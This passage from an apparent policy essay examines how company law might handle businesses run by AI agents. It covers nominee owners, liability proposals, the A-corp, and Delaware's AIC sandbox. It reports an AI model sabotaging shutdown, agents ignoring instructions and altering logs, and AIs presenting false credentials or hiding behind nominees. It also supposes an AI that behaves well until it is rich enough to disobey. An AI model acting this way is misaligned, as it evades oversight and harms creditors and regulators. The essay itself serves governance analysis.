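Open Ownership makes a milder proposal, that registrars verify that directors and beneficial owners are human and consider building human checks into automated filing. Registrars that do not want AI agents to file could use CAPTCHAs, while those that allow agents could offer a direct software connection, which should make the agents' filings more accurate. The Tax Justice Network also suggests CAPTCHA-style tests but says AI may learn to solve them.

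Rosa would pass all these checks, because she can go to a police station in person. Knobel would make her liable for the company's actions if no other human is. She now only lends her name, and might want far more than £200 a month to take on that responsibility. Knobel does not specify whether she would answer for the company's debts, its crimes or only her own failure to supervise it. Punishing her for crimes she knew nothing about would be harsh, and suing her for debts would be pointless if she had no savings.

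### Liability in proportion to shares

Knobel's most radical proposal came after the *Jautiva* judgment of September 2026. Limited liability gives a company's creditors little reason to care who its shareholders are. Knobel would make shareholders pay any debts the company could not meet, in proportion to their shares. Aron Salomon, who held 20,001 of his company's 20,007 shares, would have owed 99.97% of its unpaid debts. If a shareholder were itself an insolvent company, its beneficial owners would have to pay. Shareholders would also have to register their beneficial ownership before they could vote or receive dividends.

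Knobel regards transparency as a side effect. His main argument is fairness, since shareholders' gains are unlimited but their losses stop at what they invested. He notes that some firms used to have double or triple liability. As an alternative, he considers capping gains, perhaps at twice the investment, with the rest going to the state. He expects critics to object that his proposal would discard the benefits of limited liability along with its harms. He replies that limited liability was meant to encourage individuals to invest, but multinationals now use it to isolate risks within their own groups. He accepts that the idea needs more work to avoid unwarranted consequences.

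The proposal gives owners a reason to register, because votes and dividends depend on it, but liability for debts also gives them a reason to put the shares in the name of somebody with no money. An AI could choose penniless nominees for the same reason. Suppliers might then refuse credit to companies with such shareholders, which would make those companies less useful. Liability would not work at all against a memberless company, because it has no shareholder to pay its debts.

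### Companies that AIs run openly

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose the "A-corp" (short for algorithmic corporation), a new kind of company that AIs would run and humans would own. It would be a legal person like any other company. Its founders would have to disclose its owners, and a change of ownership would take effect only once it was on the public record. A buyer would therefore have a reason to register, much as an overseas company does when buying land in Britain.

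The A-corp is meant to solve two problems of identity. One, which Arbel and colleagues call "thin" identity, is connecting an AI's action to a human. In their example, a household lets an AI speed up its internet connection. The AI makes 17 copies of itself and consults several other companies' models. Three months later, FBI agents visit because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the programs no longer exist, and nobody can establish which of them made the decision or whom it was working for.

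"Thick" identity means working out which AIs act together as one agent, so that a penalty affects the right one. Arbel and colleagues compare the problem to identical twins, Anna and Betty. If the courts always punish Anna for what Betty does, and Betty does not care about Anna, Betty has no reason to stop. If both twins are content as long as either succeeds, punishing only one of them deters neither. Copies of an AI could likewise be indifferent to each other or content as long as one of them succeeds.

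For thin identity, each A-corp would have a secret digital key. The law would treat an action as the company's only if it was signed with that key or with a more limited permission derived from it. For example, the AI in charge could let one copy spend up to $100 and another only read the network settings. A bank or supplier would check the signature against a public register in a fraction of a second, and an investigator could trace it back to the company and its owner. Browsers already use similar technology to check websites.

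This would make the AI's role visible, but the listed owner could still be Rosa. The proposal describes in detail how to verify a signature but includes much less about how to verify that the owner is genuine.

Unlike Knobel, Arbel and colleagues would keep limited liability, at least at first. They want people to use the new form, and argue that punishing an owner who could not have prevented the harm deters nobody. Courts could still pursue owners who gave the company too little capital, mixed its money with their own or ordered the wrongdoing.

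### Would AIs sort themselves into companies?

Arbel and colleagues do not expect officials to work out which AIs belong together. They think the AIs would do this themselves, for reasons that come down to five premises:

1. AI agents pursue goals and change their behaviour when costs change.
2. Every goal requires resources, above all computing power.
3. AI agents hold those resources through A-corps.
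4. The AI with the key shares control only with AIs that have the same goals, because others would spend the assets on something else.
5. If it chooses badly, the AIs fight over the assets and the company fails, so the companies that survive are those that pursue consistent goals.

If all five hold, each surviving A-corp behaves like a single agent, and the threat of a fine should influence it.

The first premise is plausible for a single task, since an agent will try another tool when one stops working. But a fine may come a year after the offence, so the argument holds only if the agent's goals last that long. Arbel and colleagues cite a Palisade Research experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. The model resisted less when it was told to let "the machine" shut down instead of "yourself". An agent whose behaviour depends on the wording of an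 instruction may not protect a company's assets from one month to the next.

The second premise is hard to dispute, because an AI cannot run without a computer. But the AI could use its owner's subscription or break into somebody else's system instead of owning the computer, which makes the third premise much weaker. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption would not be enough, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with the AI, some AIs would present false credentials, and some customers would prefer not to know. They want to require AIs to use A-corps for economically significant actions, and to require businesses to check the AIs' credentials. A business that did not check could share liability for the harm.

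Even then, the resources would belong to the human owner. Arbel and colleagues admit in a footnote that an owner whose aims differed from the AI's might take out all the money as dividends and close the company. They think the owner of a successful company might instead pay the AI by letting it spend some of the money on its own goals. Otherwise, a fine would cost the owner money but might do little to deter the AI, unless its goals depended on the company's wealth, as they might if its task were to make the business grow.

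The fourth premise assumes that an AI can judge what other AIs want. Arbel and colleagues concede that it may not even know its own goals, and rely on the fifth premise to correct its mistakes. Markets eliminate firms that waste their money, but a company that consistently cheats customers and never gets caught would survive, so selection might produce companies that are consistent but not honest. Selection also works only after a company has failed, when it may owe its victims more than it has. The owner could then start another company. Arbel and colleagues expect registration and capital costs to discourage this but suggest no amounts.

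They also consider an AI that behaves well until it is rich enough to stop obeying. They reply that the state could see and seize an A-corp's assets, and that other A-corps would want to protect a legal order they benefit from. This helps only if the state can still reach the assets when the AI stops obeying.

The case for thin identity does not depend on any of these premises. A public record showing that an AI runs a company and which human owns it would be useful even if AIs never sorted themselves into stable companies.

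On 29 May 2026, Argentina's government proposed a simpler bill that would create "Automated Companies". They would have to state in their charters that they are automated, include the word "Automatizada" in their names and pay for harm their AI agents caused. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, Arbel and colleagues complain that the bill requires neither digital keys nor disclosure of beneficial owners, and call it "A label, not a leash". The label would still show that software makes a company's decisions, which the British register does not.

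The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that making AI companies legal persons would give AI a master key to the financial, economic and political systems. The three reply that AI agents are entering those systems anyway, and that it is better if they have names and assets the law can reach.

### Delaware's supervised trial

Delaware may become the first American state to test the idea. In July 2025 its governor signed a resolution to develop a regulatory "sandbox", a supervised trial under relaxed rules, with draft legislation due by January 2026 (DeRobertis, *Gov. Meyer signs resolution to test AI in key industries*). Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez published the plan for a new type of company in Fortune on 13 July 2026, in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's secretary of state. John Nay runs Norm Ai, which leads the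 partnership developing the framework, so he has a commercial interest in what he recommends. *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (Delaware Public Media, 2026) reports that the state paid his firm $10,000 for consulting in September.

An AI agent would manage each "artificial intelligence company", or AIC. A single member would supply its capital, and would be liable for its debts only after underfunding it or using it for fraud or a wilful violation of law. A committee that includes the attorney general and the chief justice of the state's supreme court would decide which companies to admit to the test. Officials could suspend a company or ask a court to dissolve it. Each AIC would have to tell the people it dealt with that it was a test entity the state did not endorse, when the test would end, and how to complain.

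Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, says that each AI would have limits on its authority built in before it started. It would have to check planned actions against those limits and keep a detailed log. The trial would run for 30 months, with individual tests generally limited to 24 months. An AIC could do any lawful business except banking.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that the member can be "a person or an entity", so the responsible member need not be human. If the member were a memberless LLC, the chain of responsibility would end at another piece of software. The committee would probably reject such an application, but neither the announcement nor Fasken's summary mentions a duty to name the human behind a corporate member.

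Most critics have focused on the member's protection from liability. David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the idea "a solution in search of a problem", according to WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*. Andrew Baker of the University of California expects "an overly generous liability shield", according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*. Frank Burns, a state representative, thinks the shield would encourage people to use riskier models. He also suspects that Delaware wants the fees, which is plausible because companies provide about a third of the state's revenue.

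Patibanda-Sanchez replies that the state is trying to define where liability falls, not to remove it. Required capital would give victims something to claim, but only up to the amount in the company. Al Bayan's *لا بشر على كرسي المدير.. ديلاوير تختبر شركات يقودها الذكاء الاصطناعي بالكامل* reports that the draft also has an exception for some cases in which the member knows that the company is departing from its lawful purposes. Depending on its wording, the exception could make it safer for the member not to find out what the company is doing.

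An AI might tamper with the logs. Fasken points to recent incidents in which AI agents ignored instructions and altered records, and asks how officials could verify compliance if the AI can influence the evidence. Patrick Callahan, who chairs Delaware's sandbox subcommittee, told WHYY that such incidents involved technical sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments, whereas the state is proposing legal supervision. The supervisors would still need a log they could trust, so it would be safer to keep it on a system the AI could not alter.

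The AIC is not yet law. Delaware's legislature finished its session on 1 July, according to Delaware Public Media's *Delaware lawmakers mull state response to AI at national legislator conference* (2026), and Fasken reported on 30 November that the bill was on hold until lawmakers return in January 2027. In October, James Comer, the Republican who chairs the House oversight committee, demanded documents from the state by 9 November. According to WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency on AI-run companies*, his letter could signal an attempt to limit what states may do.

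### Laws that deny AI legal personhood

Open Ownership mentions American states that have passed bills against AI personhood. These bills are meant to prevent AI from holding legal rights. Without such a law, a legislature or court might one day let an AI own shares in its own name. Knobel worries in ACAMS Today that a tax haven could recognise AI agents as "artificial persons", with official names and addresses that they could use to form companies.

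A ban on AI personhood keeps an AI dependent on another legal owner, but that owner can be a company. In Bayern's method, software controls an LLC without becoming a legal person, and the same is true of the A-corp and the AIC, so the ban alone would stop none of them. Supporters could fairly answer that the ban still prevents an AI from escaping the rules on companies altogether.

Requiring a human manager would address control more directly. Arbel and colleagues note that Delaware already requires the directors of its corporations to be natural persons. If the state extended that rule to LLCs, a memberless LLC would need a human manager, though it could appoint Rosa.

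### The five companies under each proposal

The table assumes that each proposal is compulsory and that humans can no longer direct the AI. It omits Delaware's trial because participation is voluntary.

| Company | Benefit test | One verified, liable human | Proportional liability | Compulsory A-corp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amir's | Names Amir | Amir is liable | Amir pays the whole shortfall | Shows Amir as owner and AI as manager |
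| Rosa's | May name Rosa for her fee | Rosa is liable | Rosa pays if she can | Shows Rosa as owner and, if she declares it, AI as manager |
| Memberless | Names the founder if still paid | Must find a human | Nobody pays | Must find a human owner |
| Daniel Marsh's | Names whoever receives the money, if officials trace it | An effective check exposes the false identity | Creditors find nobody, or the wrong man | Depends on the identity check |
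| The hundred companies | Could reveal a shared recipient | Needs a willing human for each, or one who appears a hundred times | Each owner pays for one company | Shows AI management if declared, but not necessarily the same AI |

Knobel's proposal to require a liable human would help most with the memberless company and Daniel Marsh's company, because both would have to find a real person. The A-corp would help most with Amir's company, because the record would show the AI.

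### Declared and undeclared companies

Amir might declare his AI because he has nothing to hide. An AI that gives Rosa orders by email would probably tell her not to declare it, and would never apply to Delaware's committee. But if a compulsory form asked whether software made the company's important decisions, and Rosa knew that it did, she could not answer truthfully without revealing the AI. Lying would be an offence, so she would have more reason to refuse the job.

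A scheme for companies that declare AI control would not make undeclared ones easier to find in bulk. Suppose that 400 of the 500 AI-controlled companies in the hypothetical register of 5 million declared themselves and were no longer tested. The same test would correctly flag 90 of the remaining 100, but it would also wrongly flag the same 49,995 ordinary companies. The share of flags that were correct would fall from about 0.9% to less than 0.2%.

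Checks by banks and suppliers could help more, since they would make an undeclared company less useful. Arbel and colleagues say people acting for themselves would face no new checks. But a business that must demand credentials from AIs has to know which of its customers are AIs, so it may end up testing everyone.

The law would also have to define a company run by AI, so that someone who approves nineteen of the software's twenty suggestions knows whether to declare their company as one. A broad definition would burden ordinary shops that use AI to set prices, while a narrow one would let an owner avoid declaring by approving one decision a month.

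The burden on most founders depends on how the law checks them. A question on a form takes a minute, and Britain's online identity check is free. Under proportional liability, an honest shopkeeper could lose her house. Knobel expects in-person visits to create little red tape if the founder lives in the country, but gives no figures. At the rate of early 2026, Britain gains about 820,000 new companies a year. If each required one visit that took the founder four hours, founders would spend nearly 3.3 million hours a year on visits, before counting changes of ownership. If the visits prevented 500 AI-controlled companies a year, that would be more than 6,500 hours for each company prevented. Both the four hours and the 500 are guesses.
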